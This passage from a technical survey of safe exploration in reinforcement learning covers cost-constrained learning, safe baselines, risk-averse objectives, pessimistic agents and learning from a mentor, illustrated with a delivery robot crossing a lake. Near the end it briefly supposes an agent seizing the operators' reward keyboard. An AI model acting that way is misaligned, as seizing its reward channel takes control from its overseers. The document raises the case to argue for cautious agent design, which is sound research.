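Each day on the main street has an expected cost of 5, and the robot spends its first three days there. From day 4 on, it repeats a cycle of five days on the track and one on the main street, and its average cost is exactly 1. The price can't rise until the robot has broken the limit, so violations are part of how the method learns.

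It works even less well when accidents are rare, because the robot observes each day's actual cost, not the expected cost. The actual cost is 0 on most days and 100 on the day of an accident. The price stays at 0 and the robot takes the main street until the first accident, which happens after 20 days on average. The accident raises the price to 9.9, and the robot keeps to the track for the next 91 days before trying the main street again. A designer using a simulator can average the cost over thousands of runs before changing the price, but a robot in a real village has to have accidents to learn their cost.

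### Three demands on a learner

The robot's total violation depends on whether days below the limit can offset days above it. The robot exceeds the limit by 4 on each day in the main street and stays 0.8 below it on each day on the track. If days on the track offset days in the main street, the total never rises above 12. If only the excesses count, the total grows by 4 every six days and reaches 412 after 603 days. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have observed this kind of oscillation around the limit in practice.

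Low total violation is the weakest of three demands a designer can make. SPOT, Zuo and He's algorithm, meets it in a setting where the agent must also learn the limit itself, as when a self-driving car enters a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. It estimates the limit from a window of recent episodes that lengthens over time. Over T episodes, its regret and total violation both grow at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. A total of exactly √T would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. The average violation per episode shrinks towards zero, but the total can grow indefinitely. Zuo and He's measure also allows episodes that satisfy the limit to offset those that violate it.

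A stricter requirement is that the agent stay within the limit in every episode, including the first. Yu and colleagues argue that only this requirement suits applications where a single violation can do serious harm.

A designer can also limit the cost of each step, so that the agent can't make up for a dangerous turn by driving carefully later. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* that this can be too cautious. For example, a drone can use a lot of power for a short time without harm, as long as its battery lasts until it lands.

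Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) study limits on the cost of each step in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*. They call an action safe if its average cost is within the limit and every state it may lead to also has a safe action. An action that costs nothing is therefore unsafe if it may lead to a state with no safe action. Because the limit applies to average cost, a limit of 0.01 per step permits a 1% chance of a cost of 1.

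The algorithm from Zuo and colleagues, SVAE, assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't need to be given one. It identifies unsafe actions partly by taking them, so it exceeds the limit while it learns. Over K episodes, the total excess grows at most in proportion to √K, and far more slowly if unsafe actions exceed the limit by a clear gap. Regret is also at most of order √K, and it grows only as a power of log K when nothing that happens under a safe policy is random. Zuo and colleagues observe that a safety constraint can therefore make learning easier, because it rules out some of the actions with unpredictable results.

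### Exploring from a safe baseline

Algorithms that avoid violations from the start need a baseline policy whose expected cost the designer knows is below C, just as the methods that certify safe ground need a safe starting point. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) analyses a method that mixes such a baseline with an exploratory policy.

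Suppose the robot wants to try a lane it has never used. The track is its baseline, with an expected cost b = 0.2. For the lane it has only a pessimistic cost w = 5, an upper bound that is very likely to hold given what it has observed so far. Each morning it chooses the lane with probability x and the track otherwise, and then keeps to its choice all day. Its expected cost is at most

xw + (1 − x)b,

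which stays within C as long as

x ≤ (C − b)/(w − b) = (1 − 0.2)/(5 − 0.2) = 1/6.

It may therefore explore in at most one episode in six. Other values give other rates, again with C = 1.

| Expected cost of the baseline | Pessimistic cost of the exploratory policy | Highest rate of exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 episode in 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 episodes in 7 |
| 0.2 | 1 or less | Every episode |
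| 0.2 | 100 | 1 episode in 125 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 episode in 11 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 episode in 41 |

If the lane is harmless, the rate rises as the robot learns. A few trips lower the robot's pessimistic estimate of the lane's cost from 5 to 3, so the robot may use the lane more often. Once that estimate reaches 1, the robot no longer needs the track. If the lane is dangerous, even the robot's optimistic estimate will eventually exceed 1, and the algorithm drops the lane.

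This rule forces randomness, as ε-greedy does, but explores less often when the possible harm is greater. At the start, the pessimistic cost of an unknown policy is the highest cost possible in an episode. Most of the theory sets the cost of each step between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is the number of steps. If the worst case has no bound, as with Liaw and Plaut's unlimited damage, the rule permits no exploration.

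The guarantee applies to the robot's policy before the robot makes its random choice. On a day when it chooses the lane, the expected cost may be 5, and the people who live there bear that risk. Averaging over days is reasonable when the harm is a scratched fence that the owner can repair. If a cost of 5 stands for a 5% chance of killing someone, the rule only reduces how often the robot takes that risk, and still allows it on one day in six for as long as the robot's estimate stays at 5.

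### Why the margin sets the speed of learning

Let d be the baseline's margin, C − b. On average, the robot needs

1 + (w − C)/d

episodes for each one in which it explores. With w = 5, that is 6 episodes for a margin of 0.8 and 41 for a margin of 0.1. If the robot has to try the lane fifty times to learn what it needs, it takes about 300 days in the first case and 2,050 in the second. On most of those days it follows the baseline and forgoes whatever a better policy would have earned. The lost reward grows roughly as 1/d, so a baseline only just below the limit is safe but teaches the robot very slowly.

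The same factor appears in the regret bound of DOPE+, the algorithm by Yu and colleagues. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and K episodes, its regret is at most of order

H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / d,

plus a term that doesn't grow with K, apart from logarithms, and is proportional to 1/d². With high probability it never breaks the limit in any episode. The improvement over an earlier algorithm, DOPE, is a factor of √H, or ten for an episode of a hundred steps. The proof assumes a finite list of states, transition probabilities that don't change between episodes, and a baseline whose expected cost the agent knows.

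In each episode, DOPE+ picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of cost is within C, rather than mixing policies at random. At first, the agent knows so little that even the baseline's pessimistic cost estimate exceeds C, so it runs only the baseline for on the order of H³S²A/d² episodes. The margin d is squared because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as much data. For a small problem with ten steps, ten states, two actions and a margin of 1, the formula gives 200,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. In a simulated problem with three states, DOPE+ had less regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither exceeded the cost limit.

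Methods that list every state can't handle large problems. Kitamura and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for problems in which the transition probabilities are a linear function of d′ known features of each state and action. With high probability, their algorithm stays within the limit in every episode, and its regret is at most of order √(d′⁵H⁸K)/d plus a term proportional to 1/d². Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The previous best algorithm for such problems could break the limit, and its computing time grew as K^H. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and costs of all actions and has to learn only the transition probabilities.

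This algorithm also puts a penalty on cost, but it calculates the penalty before each episode. It searches for the lowest penalty at which the policy's pessimistic cost is within the limit. If even a very high penalty isn't enough, it runs the baseline. The number of episodes that run the baseline grows only with the logarithm of K, the total number of episodes, so it roughly doubles between a thousand episodes and a million. A penalty need not lead to violations if the agent sets it from pessimistic estimates instead of from the harm it has already done.

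Zuo and Stradi propose an algorithm, MA-OPS, that looks for a baseline with a larger margin before it starts to maximise reward. Suppose the known baseline costs 0.9, so that d = 0.1, but some policy the robot hasn't discovered yet costs only 0.2. The largest margin that any policy achieves, which they call ρ, is then 0.8. The algorithm estimates ρ optimistically, mixes promising policies with the old baseline at the permitted rate, and ends this search when it has a policy with a proven margin of at least half its estimate of ρ. In the example, this margin is at least 0.4, which raises the permitted rate of exploration from 1 in 41 to at least 1 in 11 when w is 5.

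The resulting regret is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ), omitting factors for the size of the problem. The small initial margin d now affects only the second term, which doesn't grow with K. The growing term, √K/ρ, is eight times smaller than √K/d in the example. The bound holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as transitions and average costs stay fixed.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that keeps within the limit in every episode can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Part of the argument uses two possible worlds with the same two rewarding actions. In each world one action is safe and the other is too costly, but the safe action in one world is the costly action in the other. A policy that is safe in both worlds can choose these actions only a small fraction of the time, of order d/ρ. Each try gives information of order ρ²,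 so an episode yields about dρ, and any such agent needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the worlds apart. Until then it has to leave its estimates of both actions largely uncorrected.

The main terms of these bounds are as follows, without logarithms or the factors for the size of the problem.

| Algorithm | Known safe policy | Violation while learning | Regret over K episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (Zuo and He) | Not needed | Total of order √K, with offsetting | √K |
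| SVAE (Zuo and colleagues) | Not needed | Total of order √K, without offsetting | √K at worst |
| DOPE+ (Yu and colleagues) | Needed | None in any episode | √K/d + 1/d² |
| OPSE-LCMDP (Kitamura and colleagues) | Needed | None in any episode | √K/d + 1/d² |
| MA-OPS (Zuo and Stradi) | Needed | None in any episode | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

### Falling back in the middle of an episode

The mixing rule commits the robot to one policy for a whole day. SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, can switch to the safe policy at any step. The safe policy comes from a simulator or old data and must satisfy the limit in every version of the environment that the agent considers possible at the start.

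The agent keeps a running total of the cost so far. Before each action, it makes a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take the action and follow the safe policy from then on. If the total and the estimate together are below the limit, it goes ahead, and otherwise it lets the safe policy act. Suppose the limit is 1, the robot has incurred a cost of 0.3 by noon, and its estimate for turning into a side street is 0.5. The sum is 0.8, so it turns. If the cost so far had been 0.6, the sum would have been 1.1 and the safe policy would have taken over. (The paper also discounts later costs.)

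The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the safe policy is needed less often.

Between episodes, the agent practises in its own model, where it may take dangerous actions freely. A practice run ends where the safe policy would take over in reality, and the agent receives as its reward a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the safe policy whenever it can earn more without it. A bonus for visiting uncertain places makes it explore. Earlier methods of this kind often had a separate phase of pure exploration in which the reward could be arbitrarily poor.

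Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the limit in every episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proofs assume that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the designer knows how smooth the environment is, including a bound on its RKHS norm, the quantity that makes SafeOpt's guarantee hard to secure in practice. The version they tested uses a group of neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. The proof doesn't automatically apply to this version, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

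In the experiments, the safe policies came from simulations that differed from the environment where the agent then learned. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on five simulated tasks, some of them from Safety Gym, a benchmark from 2019. It did at least as well as any competitor that also stayed within the limit. Two of the three competitors were standard methods for CMDPs with no guarantee during learning. The costs were usually averages over 128 runs, so the results show that the expected cost was acceptable, but individual runs could still have gone badly.

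One test compared using the learned safe policy as a fallback with simply braking. The robot had to find a target half as large as the one its first policy had learned on. Both versions met the limit, but the one that braked learned more slowly. An agent that learned its own policy from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, even with the learned safe policy as its fallback. A safe baseline therefore prevents harm and also brings the agent to places where it can learn something useful.

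Wendl and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car, which chose actions 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started with a policy learned in a simulator. On average over five repetitions, it roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. In a second test, the car started with a policy learned from about ten minutes of real driving data and again improved without exceeding the limit.

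### Checking a policy in many possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the uncertainty penalty with a more direct check. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws random versions of the environment that are compatible with what the agent knows, and considers only policies that keep the expected cost below a slightly tightened limit in all of them. After each episode, it adjusts the versions to fit the new data.

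The guarantee requires enough versions that at least one is likely to be close to the truth. A policy that is safe in all of them is safe in that one too, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The number of versions required can grow very quickly with the number of variables that describe the robot's state. If a random version has a 1% chance of being close enough for each variable, a robot with one variable needs 300 versions for a 95% chance that at least one is good, and a robot with four needs about 300 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their simpler simulations and five neural networks on more complex tasks, and they state that their theorems don't cover the use of neural networks.

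Even so, checking against a few versions worked much better than checking against one. On two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. An otherwise similar agent that checked its policies only against the average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover went wrong in the same way when it planned for the average world.

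SBSRL also has an explicit rule for when to stop exploring. In each episode, the agent must choose a policy that will pass through enough uncertainty for it to learn something. If the policy with the highest expected reward doesn't meet this requirement, the agent gives up some reward to learn more. When no policy that passes the safety check is informative enough, the agent stops exploring and maximises reward.

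Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes, and that the final policy is then almost as good as the best one the agent could have reached safely. A policy is safely reachable if a continuous series of policies connects it to one that was safe at the start, and every policy in the series stays below the limit by some margin. If the only way to a better policy leads through dangerous ones, the agent never finds it, just as SafeOpt never finds the sound ice at 150 metres.

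In a test on the same type of race car, SBSRL started from a policy it had learned from recorded real drives. Over three repetitions, it earned more reward than that policy while staying within the cost limit, and the version that relied on average predictions had higher costs. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with tyres, so even a bad mistake did little damage, and the car could start again.

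Both race-car papers describe learning without such restarts as an open problem. If an accident can destroy the car for good, a limit on the expected cost of each episode is little help in predicting how long the car will last.

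## Risk-sensitive and pessimistic exploration

A limit on expected cost may still allow too much risk of rare, large losses. If so, the designer can have the agent score its actions with a risk measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an average does.

Suppose the delivery robot now assigns a probability of only 1% to the ice being thin. If it crosses, it gets a reward of 1 on every trip with probability 0.99, and nothing ever again with probability 0.01. Taking the road gives a certain reward of 0.9 per trip. Crossing has an expected reward of 0.99 per trip, so the break-even rule permits it.

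Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Out of a hundred equally likely cases, the worst five are one sunk robot and four safe crossings, so the crossing has a CVaR of 0.8. For a share τ of the outcomes X, Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, writes it as the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

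b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/τ.

With b = 1 and τ = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 0.8.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but weights the bad ones exponentially. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

−(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)].

This is the guaranteed amount that an agent would like as much as the gamble if its utility for an amount x were (1 − e^(−βx))/β. As β approaches 0, the value approaches the mean, and a larger β means more risk aversion. (Some papers reverse the sign of β.) The worst-case value is the lowest possible outcome, which here is 0.

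| Measure | Value of crossing | Better than 0.9? | Highest acceptable chance of thin ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | Yes | 10% |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 0.98 | Yes | 6.1% |
| Entropic, β = 5 | 0.82 | No | 0.44% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.80 | No | 0.5% |
| Worst case | 0 | No | None |

For CVaR, the limit on the probability of thin ice is τ times the break-even limit. The worst-case rule forbids the crossing however unlikely thin ice is, and it would also forbid the road if the robot's model included any chance of a tree falling on the robot.

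Entropic risk also depends on the units. If the robot compares discounted totals of 100, 90 and 0 instead of amounts per trip, the mean and CVaR lead to the same choices as before. But with β = 1, the entropic value of crossing drops to 4.6, and the robot refuses a crossing it accepted with per-trip amounts. The designer has to divide β by 100 to get the same choice.

The choice of route also depends on whether the designer applies CVaR to each robot or to the whole fleet. Suppose a hundred robots each cross a different lake, with independent 1% risks of sinking. In the worst 5% of cases, an average of about 3.4 robots sink, so the fleet earns 96.6 per trip, compared with 90 by road. A designer who applies CVaR to the fleet would therefore choose the lakes, while one who applies it to each robot separately would choose the road. If all hundred cross the same lake and sink together, the fleet's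 CVaR is 80, so the road is better by this measure.

### Chance and ignorance

The 1% can describe two different lakes. On the first, random cracks sink one robot in a hundred, and no inspection can predict which. On the second, the ice will hold either every robot or none, and the robot gives a 1% probability to "none". The second kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from the agent's ignorance and evidence could reduce it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. An observer learns more about the bias from each flip, but the next flip remains just as random. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives fixed obstacles as an example of a danger that an agent can avoid entirely once it knows enough.

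A robot can be averse to one kind of uncertainty without being averse to the other. A robot averse only to ignorance computes its average reward in each world it considers possible, then takes the CVaR of those averages. A robot averse only to chance computes the CVaR of its reward within each world, then averages the results.

| The robot is averse to | Lake with random cracks | Lake with unknown ice |
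|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance only | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Ignorance only | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) handles both with a single utility function instead of separate mechanisms.

More information can reduce the effect of aversion to ignorance, but not of aversion to randomness. If an engineer drills into the unknown ice and finds it thick, the value of crossing rises from 0.8 to 1. On the lake with random cracks, the value stays at 0.8 no matter how many robots have crossed.

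Aversion to ignorance also makes the drilling more valuable. A risk-neutral robot would cross the ice even without a test, so a perfect test raises its expected reward only from 0.99 to 0.999. A robot that maximizes its average reward over the worst 5% of outcomes (its CVaR) would stay on the road without the test, and the test raises its CVaR from 0.9 to 0.98. It should therefore be willing to give up almost nine times as much reward for the test. But if the robot can learn about the ice only by crossing it, the same aversion keeps it on the road, where it learns nothing about the ice.

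### An agent that learns to be cautious

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether aversion to ignorance can produce sensible caution in situations that the designer never described. They trained agents on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each agent had eleven actions. Ten stood for the digits and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, while the eleventh, "ask for help", always earned 0.25. The agent knew the actions only by their numbers and rewards, so it had to work out that the eleventh was safe. The researchers then showed it pictures of clothing or letters, with no further rewards to learn from.

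The agent's beliefs came from an ensemble of about 2,000 neural networks, each trained from a different random initialization to predict rewards. The networks' predictions were similar for digits but often differed for shoes. The most cautious agent repeatedly drew 20 networks at random and adjusted its policy to do well according to the most pessimistic one, which roughly amounts to optimizing CVaR over the worst 5%.

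When it decided about one image at a time, this agent asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often as an ordinary agent, which took the action with the highest predicted reward. The cautious agent still asked for help with fewer than 2% of the digits. The letters it didn't ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". When it looked for a policy for all the images at once, it asked for help with only about 29% of the clothing and 3% to 6% of the letters, because it was then guarding against a bad average over the whole set.

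In another task, the agents could not ask for help. Guessing digit a earned a + 1 if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 if wrong, so guessing a high digit risked more. The more cautious agents guessed lower digits on the unfamiliar images. In a third task, asking for help earned 1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and lost 11/9 otherwise. The cautious agents asked often when help was available and never when it wasn't.

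Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but on the road afterward. The ordinary agent almost always kept driving at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds.

The agent has to learn this caution. In a version of the first task with noisy rewards, guarding against the worst networks did not make an agent trained on 1% of the digits more cautious, because it hadn't yet learned that asking for help was reliable. An agent trained on 10% of the digits did become more cautious. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing on the inputs they get wrong. If they all mistake a letter for a digit, the agent answers confidently.

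The agents in these experiments had an exact model of how their actions would change the world and were uncertain only about rewards. They also stopped learning before they encountered anything new, so the results can't show whether their caution would have lasted too long.

### When caution prevents its own correction

Wang and Zhou (2025) prove in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that keeps learning and is averse to uncertainty about its environment undervalues a policy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. If the agent values an action by the average of the worst 5% of its plausible estimates, and the action's reward has standard deviation σ, this penalty is about 2.06σ/√N.

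The theorem assumes that the agent keeps collecting data about the actions the policy uses. Suppose the robot finds a new road with an average reward of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and its first four trips average 0.95. The penalty is then 0.31, so the robot values the new road at 0.64 and goes back to the old one. It would need about 150 trips before it valued the new road above 0.9, but it stops after four. Its estimate of the average is correct, so the penalty alone produces the hot stove effect.

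Wang and Zhou recognise that an agent that always followed the most cautious policy would explore too little. Their algorithm therefore draws possible worlds at random from the agent's beliefs and computes the CVaR over that sample. It draws 20 worlds for the worst 5% and 100 for the worst 1%. If it draws only one, the method becomes Thompson sampling.

The random draws make the agent explore, but they also weaken its caution about rare disasters. If the chance of thin ice is 1%, a robot using the exact CVaR stays on the road. But with 20 random draws per trip, the chance that all of them show sound ice is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and the robot then crosses the lake. Even if the chance of thin ice is 20%, the robot sets out across the lake about once every 87 trips.

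The algorithm was tested on versions of FrozenLake in which a player who falls into a hole can climb out, though it may take many attempts. The best level of caution depended on the chance that each attempt would succeed, which varied between versions.

| Chance of climbing out per attempt | Share of worst outcomes that gave the lowest regret |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% |

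Strong caution worked best when falls took a long time to undo. When falls were easy to undo, a hole could lie on a useful shortcut, and falling in taught the player that it did little harm. In a separate bandit test, an agent that looked at the worst 10% had the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000.

*Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) recommends that an agent be cautious while data are scarce and become bolder as information accumulates. This is sound if the information is about the action the agent is considering, but experience with a different action may not justify more risk. For example, ten thousand trips by road don't show that a route across ice is safe.

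Risk aversion can also keep an agent from learning a good policy. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short path where a guard occasionally appears and a longer path without one. A risk-averse agent should take the long path, but in the experiment it took neither. It had overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the estimate. An agent that explored optimistically while keeping the same risk-averse goal learned to take the long path.

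Exploration can't help an agent that has to work from a fixed set of records. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that in this setting pessimism does better if good actions appear often in the records, but optimism may do better if they are rare.

### What the regret bounds cover

A risk-averse goal doesn't imply a careful way of learning. Chen's paper analyses an algorithm that looks for the policy with the best CVaR over an episode. With S states, A actions, K episodes and total rewards between 0 and 1, the main term of its regret is of order

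√(SAK/τ),

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in general. Looking at the worst 5% instead of the mean therefore increases the main term by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Earlier work had proved this rate only for rewards spread smoothly over a range, which excluded a gamble like the ice, where the result is either 1 or 0.

But the algorithm explores optimistically. It underestimates how far an untried policy may fall short, so it would drive the robot onto the ice to learn what happens. This is compatible with the regret bound because the next episode starts afresh.

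Learning under entropic risk can take far more data. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, prove that finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of

SAH · e^(|β|G) / (β²ε²)

episodes of H steps, where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode, and they give an algorithm that achieves this up to logarithms. With G = 10 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. The main term of their regret bound grows as √K, with a factor of e^(|β|G/2)/|β|.

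The exponential arises because a strongly risk-averse agent cares about very rare failures, so it needs to know how rare they are. In the hardest cases, the probability of failure is about e^(−|β|H), and telling a good action from a bad one requires observing differences in how often they fail. This is a problem for safe exploration because an agent that can't survive a failure can't collect this evidence.

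A simulator avoids the danger, if it is accurate. Bahrami and colleagues assume one, and apply entropic risk afresh at every step to the reward still to come. To estimate the values to within ε, their method needs on the order of

SA · e^(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²)

samples, where earlier work had needed twice the exponent. With γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the exponential factor is about 10⁴³, so even a simulator is no help. With β = 0.01, which expresses the same attitude as β = 1 per trip, the factor is only 2.7.

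Another possibility is to apply the risk measure to the regret itself. In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) study how much an agent loses in the unluckiest share τ of its possible learning histories. For a fixed number of states, this loss is of order H√(AK), multiplied by a factor between √log(1/τ) and log(1/τ), so even the worst 1% of histories are only a few times worse than typical ones. This reassurance about bad luck holds only where the agent returns to the start after every episode.

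Wang and Zhou's bounds have a similar gap. For bandits, they prove that regret against the truly best action grows roughly as √T over T rounds, but the bound contains a factor of about 10⁴ for an agent that looks at the worst half of outcomes and 10¹⁴ for one that looks at the worst tenth. For MDPs, they add an exploration bonus and also get roughly √T, but they compare the agent with the best policy from its current state, so a robot under the ice adds nothing to its regret.

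### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the problem that nobody can list every disaster in advance. Their idealised agent assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds and updates them by Bayes' rule. It selects worlds from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a threshold κ. It then scores each policy by its lowest expected reward in any of those worlds, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Because the agent averages over chance within each world, it is pessimistic only about which world it is in.

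Suppose the robot gives 99% probability to a world with sound ice and 1% to a world with thin ice. With κ = 0.95, the sound-ice world alone has enough probability to reach κ, so the robot crosses. With κ = 0.995, the robot must also include the thin-ice world, where crossing is worth 0, so it takes the road.

Since a pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, a human or trusted system that can choose an action when asked. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help approaches zero.

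Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as acid getting into the lake. With at least the probability

1 − (1 − κ)/w,

the agent never causes E for the first time in its whole life. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. Here w is the prior probability of a particular imaginary world, a twin of the real one that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards.

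The proof uses the twin as follows.

1. Until E happens, the twin predicts everything that the real world does, so evidence never changes their relative probability.
2. The real world is unlikely ever to lose much of its probability. The chance that it falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
3. If κ is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably stays among the worlds that the agent plans for.
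4. Any action that would cause E is worth 0 in the twin. The agent picks an action with a better worst case or, if there is none, leaves the choice to the mentor.

For this to work, the real world must be on the agent's list. The list must also include every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and checking whether E has happened must be easy enough for the twin to stay within those limits. The rewards that the agent actually receives must always exceed some positive minimum. But the designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

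The twin is a hell world like the one in a dogmatic prior, except that the pessimistic agent may assign it a very low probability and still plan for it.

The pessimism this requires depends on w, which nobody knows for a disaster nobody has thought of. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires κ to be at least 0.99999999. The agent must then plan for practically every world with a probability above one in a hundred million, including worlds where novelties that are actually harmless lead to ruin. Cohen and Hutter also say their agent is intractable except with very simple lists of worlds, and they offer it as a model for practical approximations.

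### Good things that have never happened

The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. The first delivery over sound ice and the first poisoned lake are both unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot will cause neither on its own. Cohen and Hutter prove a corollary that, with high probability, the agent sees no way that causing the new event could help it earn reward.

The agent can still improve on its mentor by making better use of what has already happened. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit them.

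This answers part of the objection. The robot can learn better routes over roads that someone has already tested, but it has to leave the first crossing to its mentor. That works well if the mentor knows more about ice, but if the mentor is just as ignorant and never crosses, the robot never uses the shortcut and loses 0.1 on every trip.

An agent should clearly refuse to run some experiments. Suppose operators type an agent's rewards on a keyboard, and the agent is unsure whether its reward is whatever someone types or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously would value seizing it at no more than the operators' satisfaction, which would presumably be low. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal, but it is a good example of an estimate that an agent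 should leave uncorrected even though it would be easy to test.

### Risk aversion and harms missing from the reward

At the lake, the CVaR rule has the same effect as subtracting a harm from the reward. If sinking also does harm H per trip, the break-even limit on the chance of thin ice is 0.1/(1 + H), while the CVaR limit is 0.1τ. The two are equal when H = 1/τ − 1, so averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes is equivalent to counting the villagers' loss of 9, and averaging over the worst 5% is equivalent to counting a loss of 19.

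Risk aversion can therefore serve as a crude substitute for a penalty that the designer left out. It makes the robot just as cautious at a lake that nobody drinks from, and it works only if the missing harm comes with a loss of reward. If the robot's battery leaks acid during a successful crossing, the robot still earns 1, so neither CVaR nor entropic risk accounts for the poisoned water. A designer who knows about the acid should penalize the leak in the reward or limit it with a separate constraint.

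If the reward already gives every loss its proper weight, adding risk aversion counts those losses twice. When the chance of thin ice is 1%, the added aversion makes the robot give up an average of 0.09 in reward per trip to avoid a danger already included in the average reward of 0.99.

The case for aversion to ignorance is better, because the 1% estimate may itself be wrong, and a robot with many lakes to choose from tends to cross where it has underestimated the danger. If its limit is lowered from 10% to 0.5%, only a much larger underestimate will send it onto bad ice. The robot wouldn't need this margin if its beliefs were well calibrated. Until they are, the margin is a good reason to stay off the ice, and the robot should reduce it when someone drills a hole to test the ice, but not merely because time has passed.

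None of this covers a harm that the reward omits and no one has foreseen. The pessimistic agent does have some protection, since the twin world attaches a loss to the first leak even if the real reward never would. But another twin attaches the same loss to the first harmless crossing, and the agent can't tell which event is actually harmful without outside help.

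## Asking a mentor instead of trying

The robot may not be able to tell a harmless crossing from a disastrous one, but someone else may. Suppose a villager has known the lake for forty years, and the robot can hand her the controls by radio at any time. If she steers it onto the ice, it learns that the crossing is safe without relying on its own estimate. An agent could solve even the Heaven or Hell problem, where it has two untried actions and no evidence about either, by seeing which one someone who knows the answer chooses.

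Asking can also be worth a long wait. If the chance of thin ice is 20%, the robot could stand idle for eight trips while waiting for a reliable answer and still earn more on average than if it kept to the road.

Unlike a simulator or a passing fisherman, a mentor can respond to the agent's exact situation. The remaining questions are when the agent should ask and what it may conclude from the answer.

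### A mentor who is merely sane

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the environment never resets, and the agent has one extra action that lets the mentor choose for a single step. The mentor's choice affects the world exactly as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the choice and its result.

The mentor has to be "sane", which means that it never takes an action that gives up value in the long run, and that in every state it has a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task. In a bandit, where no action does lasting harm, a mentor that chooses at random is sane if ε is small enough, so an agent that always delegated could do very badly.

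The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor's habits.

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
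3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

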